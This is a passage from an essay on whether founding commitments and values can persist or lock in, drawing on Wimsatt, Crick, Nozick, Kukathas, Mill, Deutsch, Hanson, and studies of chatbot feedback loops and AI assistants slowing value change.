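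### Features that everything else depends on

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt uses the term *generative entrenchment* for how much of a system depends on one of its parts. The more that depends on a part, the more of the system a change to it will break, so such changes survive less often. Unlike legal entrenchment, this can happen without anyone writing a clause to protect the part. In culture, Wimsatt looks at skills that people learn early and build on later. A country can revise the spelling of a word quite easily, but replacing its alphabet affects every book, sign and school.

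A founding commitment could become hard to remove because other institutions depend on it. If contracts, elections and courts depend on equal legal standing, a government that abolished it would have to rebuild all of them. But bad institutions become entrenched this way too. By 1860 the cotton trade, much of the credit and most of the politics of the American South depended on slavery, and ending it took a war.

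Biology's best-known example is the genetic code, the set of rules that matches each group of three chemical letters in a gene to one of the twenty kinds of amino acid that cells use to build proteins. Bacteria, tobacco plants and people all use very nearly the same code. In *The Origin of the Genetic Code*, Crick (1968) discussed an explanation he called the *frozen accident*. The matching may have arisen largely by chance, but changing it now would alter many highly evolved proteins at once. The organism would die or be badly handicapped unless many other mutations happened to correct the damage at the same moment.

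The genetic code was probably more flexible at first. Crick supposed that early organisms used only a few amino acids and made a small number of crude proteins. A new amino acid could enter the code if it improved at least one protein by more than it harmed the rest. As organisms came to depend on more and better proteins, fewer additions could meet this condition, and eventually none could. The code may have stopped at what he calls a "local minimum", where every small change makes it worse even if a much better code exists. If founding commitments freeze in this way, the ones that last will be those in place when other institutions began to depend on them, whether or not they were the best available.

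Crick complained that the frozen accident theory could loosely explain anything, and he could not say why several genetic codes had not survived side by side. The code is also not completely fixed. American Scientist's *Ode to the Code* compares it to the qwerty keyboard, which is too widespread to replace, but adds that the accident is "not quite frozen". In the mitochondria of human cells, for instance, one of the usual stop signals codes for an amino acid.

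Oak trees, octopuses and people all evolved with almost the same genetic code. In *The Theory of Facilitated Variation*, Gerhart and Kirschner (2007) argue that animals could vary so much partly because some of their features hardly change. They report that 79 per cent of mouse genes have sequences that date from before the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. In their account, most new traits since then have come from using old components at new times, in new places and in new amounts.

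A bat's wing shows how this could work. If a mutation lengthens the bones of a forelimb, the limb also needs longer muscles, new nerve connections and more blood vessels, but it does not need a separate mutation for each. Muscle cells take their positions from signals in the developing bone and skin, nerves send out too many fibres and keep those that reach a muscle, and blood vessels grow towards tissue short of oxygen. These processes hardly change, but they adjust to the shape of the bones, which allows that shape to evolve.

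Beaks provide some experimental evidence. Galápagos finches with large, heavy beaks produce the protein Bmp earlier in development and in larger amounts than finches with small beaks. When researchers added Bmp to chick embryos, the chicks grew deep, broad beaks whose parts fitted together and joined the skull properly. Gerhart and Kirschner ask whether their theory is only a rationalisation after the fact. The beak experiment reasonably answers that doubt for one trait, because a single change produced many coordinated ones.

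Some fixed features of a society may increase variety in a similar way. Strangers who know that a court will enforce their agreement can start a bakery, a monastery or a theatre without having to trust one another. Toleration is probably the clearest case. People could in principle found thousands of sects, but they will found very few where the authorities burn heretics. The count of twenty features leaves out this effect because it includes every fixed feature only as a loss of variety.

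The comparison fails in other respects. People have to decide what equality means, and may change their answer while keeping the word, whereas cells do not have to decide what the genetic code means. People can also plan the many simultaneous corrections that evolution could only reach by luck. Sweden, for example, moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on one night in September 1967, after four years of preparation. The greatest difference is that the genetic code places almost no limit on how organisms treat each other, and parasites such as tapeworms use it too. A commitment to equal rights is meant to prevent some ways of living at other people's expense, so the diversity of life is weak evidence about how much variety such a commitment would allow.

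### Many communities under one set of rules

The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to design a society that fixes as little as possible. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he lists dozens of people, among them Socrates, Moses, Elizabeth Taylor and the chess champion Bobby Fischer, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He finds that impossible to believe. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people can start or join any kind of community they like and leave when they want to. Nobody may impose a community on anyone else. A central authority stops communities from invading each other, settles their disputes and protects each person's right to leave.

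Nozick also argues that even if a single society were best for everyone, human beings are so complicated that nobody could work out what it was like by designing it. He prefers what he calls a *filter device*, in which many groups try out their ideas and people abandon or modify the communities they dislike. This resembles natural selection, but it has the advantage that people keep records, so they can retry an old way of life when conditions change. Evolution cannot easily bring back a mutation that once failed.

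The communities in Nozick's framework need not be liberal. They may ban books, regulate sex or require members to share all their property, and a communist community may refuse to let one member keep a private income. Nozick thinks a nation should not be allowed to do these things, partly because people in a small community have to face behaviour they dislike every day, whereas citizens of a nation can mostly avoid it. A free framework might contain no capitalist institutions.

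He also considers whether a permanent framework would repeat the usual fault of utopias by fixing everything in advance. He answers that it should be "fixed as voluntary", because the rigidity is at such a general level, but that its details should stay open to improvement. He even allows people to sell themselves into slavery. If everyone did so, he says, the framework would stop operating until the next generation came of age. That recovery depends on a rule that parents cannot sign away their children's freedom, and over a million years this rule would matter a great deal.

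The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would fix less still. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) describes his picture of society as an archipelago of self-governing communities, with no higher authority imposing its values on them. People are free to leave, and slavery and physical coercion are prohibited, but a community need not value freedom or equality, or teach its members how to choose between ways of life. Kukathas thinks conscience is the most important human motive, and that forcing liberal rights on people who reject them makes them live against it.

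Kukathas (2001) imagines two societies that both start from the principle that aggression is wrong. In the Federation of Liberty, outsiders may never use force to interfere in a community that has not attacked them. They don't have to return runaways, but they may not break in to rescue prisoners. Kukathas accepts that, in theory, every community in the Federation could be a tyranny. In the Union of Liberty, people may give up their freedoms only by their own consent, and outsiders may step in to enforce this. The Union then needs one official account of what liberty means, which Kukathas says is still an orthodoxy even if it is libertarian, and a court with the final say on it. He expects the most powerful groups to capture that court.

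Children are the hardest case for both Nozick and Kukathas. In *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (2009), Kukathas contrasts adults who join a religious commune and give it all their property with children who are born there without choosing to be. Nozick thinks somebody must make sure children know about other ways of life, but he sees that parents may not want them to hear about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He leaves the problem unsolved. Kukathas accepts that his archipelago would leave children "at the mercy of their groups", even where those groups practise genital mutilation.

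Courts have decided milder cases. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school at about fourteen, two years before the law allowed. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had heard from only one of the children. A child who stops school at fourteen can still leave the community, but will find it harder to earn a living elsewhere.

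The right to leave also does little for adults who cannot use it. Kukathas describes Fatima, who is content with her life as a wife and mother in a traditional village. He considers her free because nobody would stop her from leaving, even if she does not know that she could. Baccarini and Perhat respond with the example of Meliha, who lives in a similar place and thinks it unjust, but has never heard of anywhere different. Even if she learned of such a place, they add, the journey would probably kill her, and she has no skills to support herself there.

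Kukathas's defence is that every choice means giving something up. An employer who raises someone's wages does nothing wrong, even though that person would now lose more by leaving. But the employer has improved one option, while Meliha's community has ruined all the others by keeping her ignorant. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that a constitutional state should guarantee everyone the education and means to make a real choice. This seems right, but it raises the Union's difficulty again, because somebody has to judge which communities are giving their members enough.

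Communal property makes leaving even harder. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Hutterite colony in Manitoba had expelled members for joining another church, and they sued for a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were entitled to nothing, because members owned everything in common and had no individual share. Nozick suggests that people could protect themselves by contract, for example by requiring a community to compensate them if it later changes its character. Such a contract would not help people who grew up in the community, because they had no chance to negotiate before joining.

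Some communities will also reject the framework itself. Nozick calls people who want to force everyone into one way of life imperialistic utopians, and relies on the central authority to restrain them. That authority could stop an invasion, but it would have no reason to act against a community that simply grew. If such a community started with 1 per cent of the population, kept its children as members and grew 1 per cent a year faster than everybody else, it would be the majority after about 460 years. A framework that fixes only non-interference might therefore last a long time and then have hardly any supporters left. Teaching every child about the alternatives would reduce this danger, but it would exclude communities that can survive only by keeping their children ignorant.

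### Settlements light-years apart

Nozick's communities are close enough for people to move between them and for one authority to protect them all. Interstellar distances would remove both conditions. The nearest star is a little over four light-years away, so a reply to a message sent there would take more than eight years. If a settlement a thousand light-years away abolished equal rights, Earth would learn of it a thousand years later. A force that left at once and travelled at a tenth of the speed of light would take another ten thousand years to arrive, and by then the settlement might have changed its laws many times.

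Delay would damage a shared culture less than it would damage law enforcement. Earth could broadcast its books and arguments continuously, and distant settlements could read them as people today read Plato. But they could not take part in one debate, and each could stop listening. Spoken Latin turned into several languages in about a thousand years among people who lived only weeks of travel apart. Settlers would have to take any means of enforcement with them, perhaps copies of the AI guardians that *AGI and Lock-in* describes, and each copy would have to interpret the commitments by itself.

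The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space threatens civilisation and perhaps the species. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, identifies war between planets as a particular concern of the book. One of Deudney's arguments is that as long as all the enemies in a war are human, anyone who releases a sufficiently deadly germ is likely to die of it too, but that this restraint disappears once settlers have evolved into separate species. Bayesian Investor replies in a 2023 review, also titled *Dark Skies*, that smallpox devastated the Americas even though everyone involved was human. On that view, safety depends mostly on how quickly people develop defences. Deudney also expects colonies to be more despotic than Earth. He may be right about small ones, where a government that controls the air supply can threaten people in a way that no government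 on Earth can.

In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, the philosopher Émile Torres draws on Deudney, evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that settling space could make human extinction more likely. Populations would grow apart in body and outlook, no common government could police them, and each would have reason to fear an attack. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes Torres's conclusion that, when it comes to postponing colonisation, "the longer the delay, the better". In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković calls this picture of a war of all against all largely flawed. He worries more that such arguments will hold people back from flourishing in space.

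Divergence is dangerous only if the settlements can hurt each other and have some reason to. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be very hard to conquer. If so, settlements might safely grow as different as they liked, because they could not destroy each other. Nobody yet knows whether attack or defence would have the advantage over such distances, and the argument between Deudney and his critics depends heavily on the answer.

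Distance between settlements makes founding commitments less likely to survive everywhere but more likely to survive somewhere. Suppose a thousand settlements develop independently. If each has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a commitment, the chance that all of them keep it is about one in 23,000. If each has only a 1 per cent chance, at least one will almost certainly keep it. In practice the settlements would not be fully independent, because they would start with the same laws and possibly the same hidden mistakes. And if a commitment survives in only ten of the thousand settlements, it does not help people born in the other 990, who live too far away to move to one of the ten.

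### Three societies with the same commitments

Nozick asks anyone who describes a utopia to say what would happen to marriage, child-rearing, property and religion. Three imaginary societies could differ greatly on these matters and still keep every commitment on the working list of Enlightenment values.

One possible civilisation is a federation of farming towns whose citizens are all biological humans and live for about ninety years. Grandparents, cousins and lodgers share large houses and raise the children together. Each town owns its land and reassigns the fields by lot every twenty years, and people use money only to trade with other towns. Nearly everyone is religious. Most towns have one main faith and pay for its festivals, but they let other faiths build temples, and anyone may argue with the priests in the market square. At sixteen, every child spends a year in a different town,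 and parents may not refuse.

That year away causes most of the conflict. The stricter towns say it destroys their religion because a third of their children never come back, and they ask to keep their children at home. If the federation agrees, it will be raising people like Meliha, but if it refuses, some towns will die out because of a rule they voted against. Evidence also causes conflict when a town's priests teach that prayer cures an infection and parents believe them. Adults may refuse medicine for themselves, but the federation has to decide whether they may refuse it for a child.

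In one possible society, machines do all the necessary work and people live for ten thousand years. Almost everything is private property, including the machines. Marriages are contracts that last thirty years and often end without bitterness. Children are rare, and most people treat religion as a branch of history. Parents choose their children's bodies and talents from what Nozick, in a note on genetic engineering, calls a "genetic supermarket". As a result, some citizens can breathe under water and others sleep through the winter. Nozick liked the idea because no central planner would decide what future people should be like.

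Very long lives could leave the young with little power. If everyone lives exactly ten thousand years and the population is steady, people under a hundred make up 1 per cent of it. They have equal votes and can argue as freely as anyone, but they may never win an election, and people born thousands of years earlier own nearly all the machines. It is hard to say that the young consent to the government in more than a formal sense. Letting parents choose their children's traits is also a danger. If parents begin to choose obedient children, those children may consent to anything, and Lewis's complaint about conditioning would then apply to ordinary families, even without central Conditioners.

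The citizens of the remaining society are digital minds, some descended from human brains and others designed from scratch. They can copy themselves, so a family may consist of forty versions of one person that split off at different ages. Every mind gets an equal basic share of computing power and may trade whatever it does not use. About half the citizens belong to a religion whose members join their minds for a few days each year. The others find this repulsive and say so in public, and nobody punishes either side.

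This society has difficulty with voting. If each copy of a citizen has a vote, a citizen whose copies doubled in number every day would have over a million votes in twenty days, and whoever can afford the most computing power wins the election. If all the copies share one vote, a copy that has come to disagree with the others has no vote of its own, though it is as much a person as they are. The society might let a copy vote only after it has lived separately for fifty years, but then some adults would lack full rights.

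Free reasoning is also at risk, because these citizens can edit their own minds. Suppose a believer begins to doubt the religion, finds the doubt painful and has it removed. The edit is voluntary and harms nobody else. But if a majority of citizens had every doubt removed, they could still hold public debates, but none of them would be able to change sides.

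## Could a free society stop changing without being forced to?

A society whose citizens had edited away their doubts could keep its elections, equal rights and free speech for a million years and never again use them to change anything important. That would be value lock-in, and the range of likely values could be as narrow as under a dictator. It might also be harder to prevent, because there would be no ruler to overthrow and a free society may have no right to forbid the choices that lead to it.

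### Changing together

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), described a milder version of this danger. He thought people could be bound by custom even where no law constrained them. In the Europe of his day, people could change, "provided all change together". They had given up the fixed costumes of their ancestors for fashions that changed once or twice a year, but everyone still had to dress like everyone else. Mill concluded that they were changing for the sake of change, because people choosing clothes for beauty or convenience would not all have changed their minds at the same moment.

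Mill worried about uniformity because people learn from those who are unlike them. Seeing another way of living may help someone notice a fault in their own, or combine the best of both. He credited Europe's progress to its many different classes and nations, which had tried to suppress one another and mostly failed. Suppose a hundred towns run their schools in different ways, and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of finding a much better method. The chance that at least one finds it in a decade is 63 per cent, but this falls to 1 per cent if the towns copy each other so closely that they are in effect running a single experiment.

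Most of the causes of uniformity that Mill listed are things a free society wants. Education gives people the same stock of facts, better transport mixes them together, and trade lets all classes pursue the same ambitions. Political reform levels social ranks, which also removes the powerful people who could once protect an unpopular opinion. Mill borrowed from the German writer Wilhelm von Humboldt the idea that human development needs both freedom and a variety of situations, and he thought England was losing the variety. He also thought people had to resist early, because those who live with uniformity for long enough become unable to imagine anything else.

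Mill's main example was China, which he believed had stood still for thousands of years after wise men gave it a good set of customs. He was wrong about its history. As he published *On Liberty*, the Taiping rebels were fighting to overthrow the Chinese dynasty, abolish private ownership of land and ban foot-binding. His warning that Europe would become "another China" has not come true, as Europeans have since given women the vote and built welfare states. The World Values Survey gives him some support because it shows that values in neighbouring countries have become more alike, but it also shows that the world's regions have moved apart. Pressure to conform can also spread a reform quickly once enough people support it. Mill was probably right about what makes people alike, but uniformity has not yet stopped them from changing.

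### The case that criticism never runs out

The physicist David Deutsch gives the fullest argument that a society with a tradition of criticism will keep changing. His 1994 essay *The evolution of culture*, which he later reworked for his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), starts from the *meme*, Richard Dawkins's word for an idea that affects people's behaviour and passes from one person to another. Memes last if people keep passing them on, whether or not they do anyone any good. Deutsch thinks they can last in two nearly opposite ways.

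*Anti-rational memes* last by disabling people's ability to criticise them. Deutsch's example is parents who have lost their faith but still give their children a religious education because they would feel too guilty otherwise. Where such memes dominate, the society is *static*, and its morals and technology change little within a lifetime. Adults in static societies prevent most dissent by training children out of having new ideas. Every static society also has some kind of inquisition, which deals with the few dissidents who remain.

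*Rational memes* last because people examine them and find them useful. In a *dynamic* society, people have many purposes and keep changing them, so an idea has to survive unpredictable criticism. Deutsch argues that true and deep ideas have the best chance. They also cause further change, because people who understand an idea can put it to new uses. For example, if people know that a fruit is poisonous, some will use it on their enemies and others will find that a small dose works as a medicine.

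Deutsch argues that a society cannot stand still unless something disables its members' minds. He reasons that people always suffer from something, and over a lifetime somebody will think of a small improvement, such as a better tool or a kinder way to treat children. If it works, they will tell their friends, and the idea will spread and raise new problems for others to solve. In a static society this never happens, although thousands or millions of people want better lives. Deutsch concludes that they must have lost the ability to think of such improvements.

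Once change begins, it should therefore reinforce itself. Anti-rational memes suit the conditions they evolved in and adapt slowly, so they become less suited to a society as it changes, and each rational meme that replaces one produces more change. Deutsch calls this process the Enlightenment. In a passage of *The Beginning of Infinity* reproduced by Quotewise, he adds that because people are always fallible, they can improve any state they reach, without limit.

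His best example also suggests how a founding commitment could last. Newton wrote his mechanics in Latin, using his own notation. Physicists have since changed its language, mathematics, central concepts and teaching, and they now treat the theory as an approximation. Only the knowledge in it has lasted. Government by consent might survive in the same way after people have replaced every institution that first expressed it.

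Deutsch does not think this outcome is guaranteed. He calls the present mixture of the two kinds of meme unstable, and says that rational memes need a constant supply of new ideas, which the surviving anti-rational memes could cut off. He thinks most habits in Western societies still last in the old way. For instance, people unhappy with a traditional marriage often divorce and then marry someone else on the same terms. In Colwell's interview *David Deutsch* (2025), he said that progress in fundamental science had been far too slow and that people were increasingly suppressing political criticism, though he still expected Britain to correct its mistakes.

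There is little historical evidence, since Deutsch knows of only one dynamic society that has lasted, and it is a few centuries old. *The two most tragic moments in history*, an essay that draws on his book, attributes the end of Athenian progress to conquest by Sparta. But Athens restored its democracy within about a year of surrendering, and Plato founded his school there less than twenty years later. In between, the free city silenced a critic without being forced to, when a jury voted to execute Socrates.

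*Gradualist Progress and The Beginning of Infinity* argues that the Enlightenment grew out of many older lines of knowledge and was a less sudden break than Deutsch thinks. A reader replies below the essay that the Enlightenment was unique because no religion managed to stop it, whereas inquiry in the Islamic world stalled after the theologian al-Ghazali argued that God, not fire, makes cotton burn. This oversimplifies the history, since astronomers at Maragha in Persia were improving on Ptolemy about 150 years after al-Ghazali died. Still, traditions of inquiry have faded before, and sometimes the people who turned against them had been persuaded by an argument.

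Deutsch's theory has a more serious weakness. He says that rational memes do best in a changing society and anti-rational ones in a static society, so if change slowed for some other reason, ideas that resist criticism would gain the advantage. Technological maturity would be such a reason, though Deutsch would deny that inventions can run out. Even if they can't, people have to want to look for them, and a rich society with few complaints may not try very hard.

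People could also give up experiments for good reasons. Kevin Jon Fernlund, in a discussion on P2P Foundation's *Dynamic vs Static Societies*, replies to Deutsch that societies without science were sensible to distrust new ideas, because they could not test them. A free society might face a similar problem if its untried inventions were so dangerous that one failed test could kill everyone. Its citizens could debate openly and vote every year to leave things as they are.

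### Children made to agree

Even if adults rarely change their minds, a society can change through its children. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill recalls the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances mostly because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas, and he suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If so, moral progress depends on new people forming their views without too much interference from those already alive.

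Suppose that no adult ever changes their mind, and that 60 per cent of each new generation adopt a new moral view whatever their parents think. If everyone lives for eighty years and the population is steady, the new view will have a majority after about 67 years. If everyone lives for ten thousand years, it will take more than 8,300 years. If parents can choose their children's values and always choose their own, the new view will never gain a majority.

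MacAskill expects that choice to become possible. He thinks most new beings will probably be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to do the same for biological children. Even without a dictator, families who each wanted only to raise decent children could together make the moral views of their own time permanent. The result would differ from the uniformity that Mill feared, because people could still disagree. A society divided 55 to 45 on some moral question could stay divided in exactly that proportion forever.

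Canadians' views of homosexuality changed in twenty years, too quickly for births and deaths to be the likely main cause, so Planck's view that new ideas win because their opponents die is too strong as a general rule. But people may lose the ability to change their minds. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes their faith immune to any evidence, and a party member who makes their loyalty irrevocable to prove how deep it is. Moderate people might do the same if their neighbours expected it, for instance by giving themselves an unshakeable disgust for racism or communism. Some of these changes would be self-reinforcing, because a person who wants to obey a teacher might also give themselves a desire to keep wanting that.

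Even if few people choose to fix their beliefs permanently each year, the total grows over time. If people lived indefinitely and had no children, and one in a thousand of those still open to persuasion made this choice each year, half would have done so after about 700 years. After 7,000 years, fewer than one in a thousand would still be open to persuasion. The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to make the choice, which is surely wrong, since some people would always refuse. New children would also slow the process, but only if their parents left their minds open.

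Parents who value free inquiry could use the same technology to make their children curious and hard to persuade without evidence. Once people can design their children, further change therefore depends on whether the people alive when the technology arrives want descendants who might disagree with them.

### A belief that returns as evidence

A society could also settle on one view without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this could happen through large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A chatbot learns from what people write and repeats some of it to its users. Its developers then train the next version on what those users write. The paper uses "lock-in" for the point at which a group becomes confident of a false belief and evidence can no longer shift it.

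In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking new measurements, which contain random errors. The AI combines everyone's estimates and tells them the result, and each person combines that with their own measurements. The people don't realise that the AI's answer already includes their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their overconfident estimates.

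Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. One trip around the loop multiplies the old confidence by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this number is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the repeated evidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so random errors in the earliest measurements can decide the answer permanently. With a hundred people and both weights at 0.2, the number is 4. With both at 0.05, it is 0.25. Qiu and colleagues ran the model fifteen times at each of several settings. At 0.9 the groups moved towards the true value, and at 1.1 every group settled on a false value.

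A chatbot with millions of users does not necessarily pass this threshold, because people tend to give each member of a large group less weight, as Qiu and colleagues point out. If the AI averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and the number would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trusted themselves. The model also covers only questions with a true answer, so it describes a threat to the correction of beliefs by evidence but has little bearing on values that no measurement could settle.

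The researchers then simulated the loop with language models in place of people. A hundred copies of a small OpenAI model each held an opinion on one of four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. In each round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model, which had read and summarised all their opinions. On all four topics the group ended up close together near one extreme. In one case, the average opinion rose from about 0.5 to around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the loop can remove disagreement, but the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. Because the copies all came from one model, they may also have shared its biases.

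Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo.

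The researchers also checked whether the trend bent suddenly when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a bend on that date suggests that the switch caused it. On their main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could study. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after the switches, but only two results were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure.

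These results do not show that the loop exists. A new version might change what people write because it answers differently, even if it had learnt nothing from earlier users. Something else that happened around the same dates may also explain the fall in diversity. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain of the cause and call for randomised experiments. The data also record what people typed to a chatbot, which is often a task for work or school, so people could raise a narrower range of subjects without agreeing with each other any more than before.

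### How far an assistant can hold people back

Personal AI assistants might slow changes in people's values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a society in which everyone has an AI assistant that steers them towards a stored picture of their values. Because that picture comes from the past, the assistant pulls people back towards what they used to believe.

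The simplest version leaves out random changes and the influence of other people. *V* is a person's values, *M* is the assistant's picture of them, and *E* is the set of values that best suits current conditions, which the researchers call the environment. At each moment,

- *V* changes at the rate *a*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)
- *M* changes at the rate *l*(*V* − *M*).

Here *w* is how fast the person learns from the environment, *a* is how strongly the assistant pulls, and *l* is how fast the assistant updates its picture. Suppose the environment moves at a steady speed *v*. After a while the person and the assistant move at that speed too, each some distance behind. The second equation then gives *v* = *l*(*V* − *M*), so the assistant is *v*/*l* behind the person. Putting this into the first equation gives *v* = −*av*/*l* + *w*(*E* − *V*), and the person's lag behind the environment is

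*E* − *V* = (*v*/*w*)(1 + *a*/*l*).

With *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1, a person without an assistant has a lag of 0.1. An assistant with *a* = 0.2 and *l* = 0.05 multiplies this by five, to 0.5. In the same notation, Tomašev and colleagues write the lag as *v*(*a* + *l*)/(*lw*), which is the same formula. In the table, only the assistant's update speed varies.

| Assistant's updating rate, *l* | Lag | Time steps behind |
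|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 210 |
| 0 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

In every row above the last, people's values eventually change as fast as the environment does, but with a lag. An assistant that updates at all therefore delays change without locking values in permanently. The formula can't be used when *l* is zero, because it divides by *l*. In that case the assistant's picture never changes, and solving the first equation again shows that people's values move at *w*/(*a* + *w*) of the environment's speed, which is one third with these numbers. They fall further and further behind, but they stop only if people no longer learn from the environment at all.

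Change can slow down much more when people's values also shape the environment. If institutions follow public opinion, people who are behind hold the institutions back, an effect that Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation". If institutions move towards public opinion at a rate of 0.1, then by their formula society changes at half the speed that outside conditions alone would produce, even without assistants. With the assistant that has *l* = 0.05, the fraction falls to one sixth. These rates are illustrative and were not measured in people.

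The full model also includes something like Mill's pressure to conform. In one example, two groups live in circumstances that favour opposite values, +1 and −1. If people influence each other as strongly as they learn from their own circumstances, the groups settle at about +0.33 and −0.33, and stronger influence brings them closer. Developers who give all AI assistants the same values can also bring people's values closer together, even if those people never meet.

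The weakest assumption is that the environment defines the best values. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, in the basic model with a steadily changing environment, any pull from an assistant makes people worse off, and a stronger pull makes them worse off still. But this follows almost directly from the model's setup, since the environment is right by definition and the assistant knows only the past. They acknowledge that some shifts are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that attachment to older values might then protect people. The model also has the same people throughout, with no births or deaths, so it covers a generation at most.

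If a government begins to punish its critics, people who keep quiet will do better than those who speak out. In the model's terms, the environment has moved towards silence, and anyone who still speaks freely has a lag. The formula gives the same number whether people are clinging to a prejudice or to a founding commitment. Tomašev and colleagues propose assistants that weaken their pull towards a user's existing values whenever those values are far from what the environment rewards. Under such a government, these assistants would loosen people's attachment to free speech just as speaking freely became dangerous.

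## Could a free society lose its founding commitments by gradual change?

An AI assistant that weakened people's attachment to free speech would do so gradually, without anyone having to vote against free speech. A whole society could lose its commitments in the same way without AI. Robin Hanson, who doubts that values stay fixed even in institutions that last, thinks modern societies are already at risk of this. He calls the process *cultural drift*, in which a culture's shared norms change without direction because nothing reliably removes the harmful ones. Cultural drift is broader than value drift because it includes changes that reformers openly fought for and that most people now endorse.

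### Selection among whole cultures

Hanson thinks humans have outdone other animals because they copy useful behaviour from one another, so good practices spread and bad ones die out. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he distinguishes habits that one person or family can change from norms that a whole culture has to share. An office worker can try a new way of taking notes, but can't ignore the firm's rules about which decisions to document. If those rules are bad, the firm may find out only by losing business to firms with different rules. Hanson believes that norms about marriage, parenthood and morality work like the firm's rules, because people punish neighbours who break them. Such norms improve mainly when cultures with harmful norms shrink or disappear and others replace them.

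This kind of selection needs many cultures, real penalties for bad norms, circumstances that change slowly, and cultures that don't change much at random. Hanson argues that all four conditions held around 1700 and that none holds now.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities | One or two hundred nations, whose elites share one culture |
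| Penalty for bad norms | War, famine and disease destroyed weak communities | Cultures are rich and peaceful and hardly ever die |
| Pace of outside change | The world economy doubled in about a thousand years | It doubles in under twenty |
| Change from within | People tried to keep their customs | Activists and youth movements try to replace them |

Hanson argues that selection among whole groups matters, citing as evidence that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few large ones. But cultures can also copy each other's deepest norms. After 1868, for example, Japan's rulers copied foreign law, schools and armies while Japanese culture survived.

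Cultural variety has also collapsed less completely than the table suggests. In the World Values Survey, countries moved furthest apart on tolerance and self-expression. These differences are hardly superficial, which counts against Hanson's claim that modern people celebrate differences in food and festivals while living in much the same way. His best reply is that even ten distinct cultures would be very few compared with hundreds of thousands.

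Hanson expects the world's population to fall, followed by its economy and rate of innovation. He thinks liberal institutions spread partly because liberal countries were the most successful and others feared being left behind. If innovation stopped, that reason to copy them would disappear. Religious groups with many children and little interest in free inquiry would slowly replace the rest of the population, and democracy, equality between the sexes and open debate might disappear too.

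### What falling birth rates show

Low fertility is Hanson's clearest example of a harmful norm that selection has failed to correct. In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) argue that humanity has probably dropped below replacement, the number of births per woman that keeps a population stable. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that they put the world rate for 2026 at no more than 2.19 and replacement at 2.20. The United Nations estimate is 2.23, so the difference is within the margin of error. The trend is much clearer, since fertility was falling over the long term in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied. In 2025 the rate was 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.35 in Iran. If this continues, they expect the world's population to peak at about nine billion around 2056,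 almost three decades earlier than the United Nations does.

Recoveries in fertility have been weak so far. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) covers 55 countries and territories where the fertility rate was below 1.5 by 2006. The rate later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but 32 of those 40 have since fallen back below 1.5. South Korea's rate rose from a record low of 0.72 in 2023 to 0.80 in 2025, partly because many people are now in their thirties, according to The Korea Herald's *Can Korea's birth rebound close its demographic gap?* (2026). It reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, still less than half the replacement rate.

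These figures fit Hanson's theory but don't test it. Thailand, Colombia and Iran have very different politics and religions, so either they share some deep norm, as he would say, or low fertility has a cause largely unrelated to a common culture. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and having no children easier. Hanson himself lists contraception and pensions among the possible causes in *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He asked five AI language models to estimate how much more slowly societies now correct such mistakes. Their median answer was a factor of about 5.5, which would turn a fifty-year correction into one of 275 years. This is a guess, since nobody has measured the factor.

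The step from fewer people to less innovation is weaker still. Hanson relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, but *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by Hanson's interviewer, notes that Jones says his results are not a forecast. It also quotes the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who thinks modern research institutions depend less on population than invention in villages did. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing and innovating, but doubts it will arrive in time, within fifty to a hundred years. The essay reasonably calls this pessimistic. If machines did the research, liberal countries might keep their advantage however few children their citizens had.

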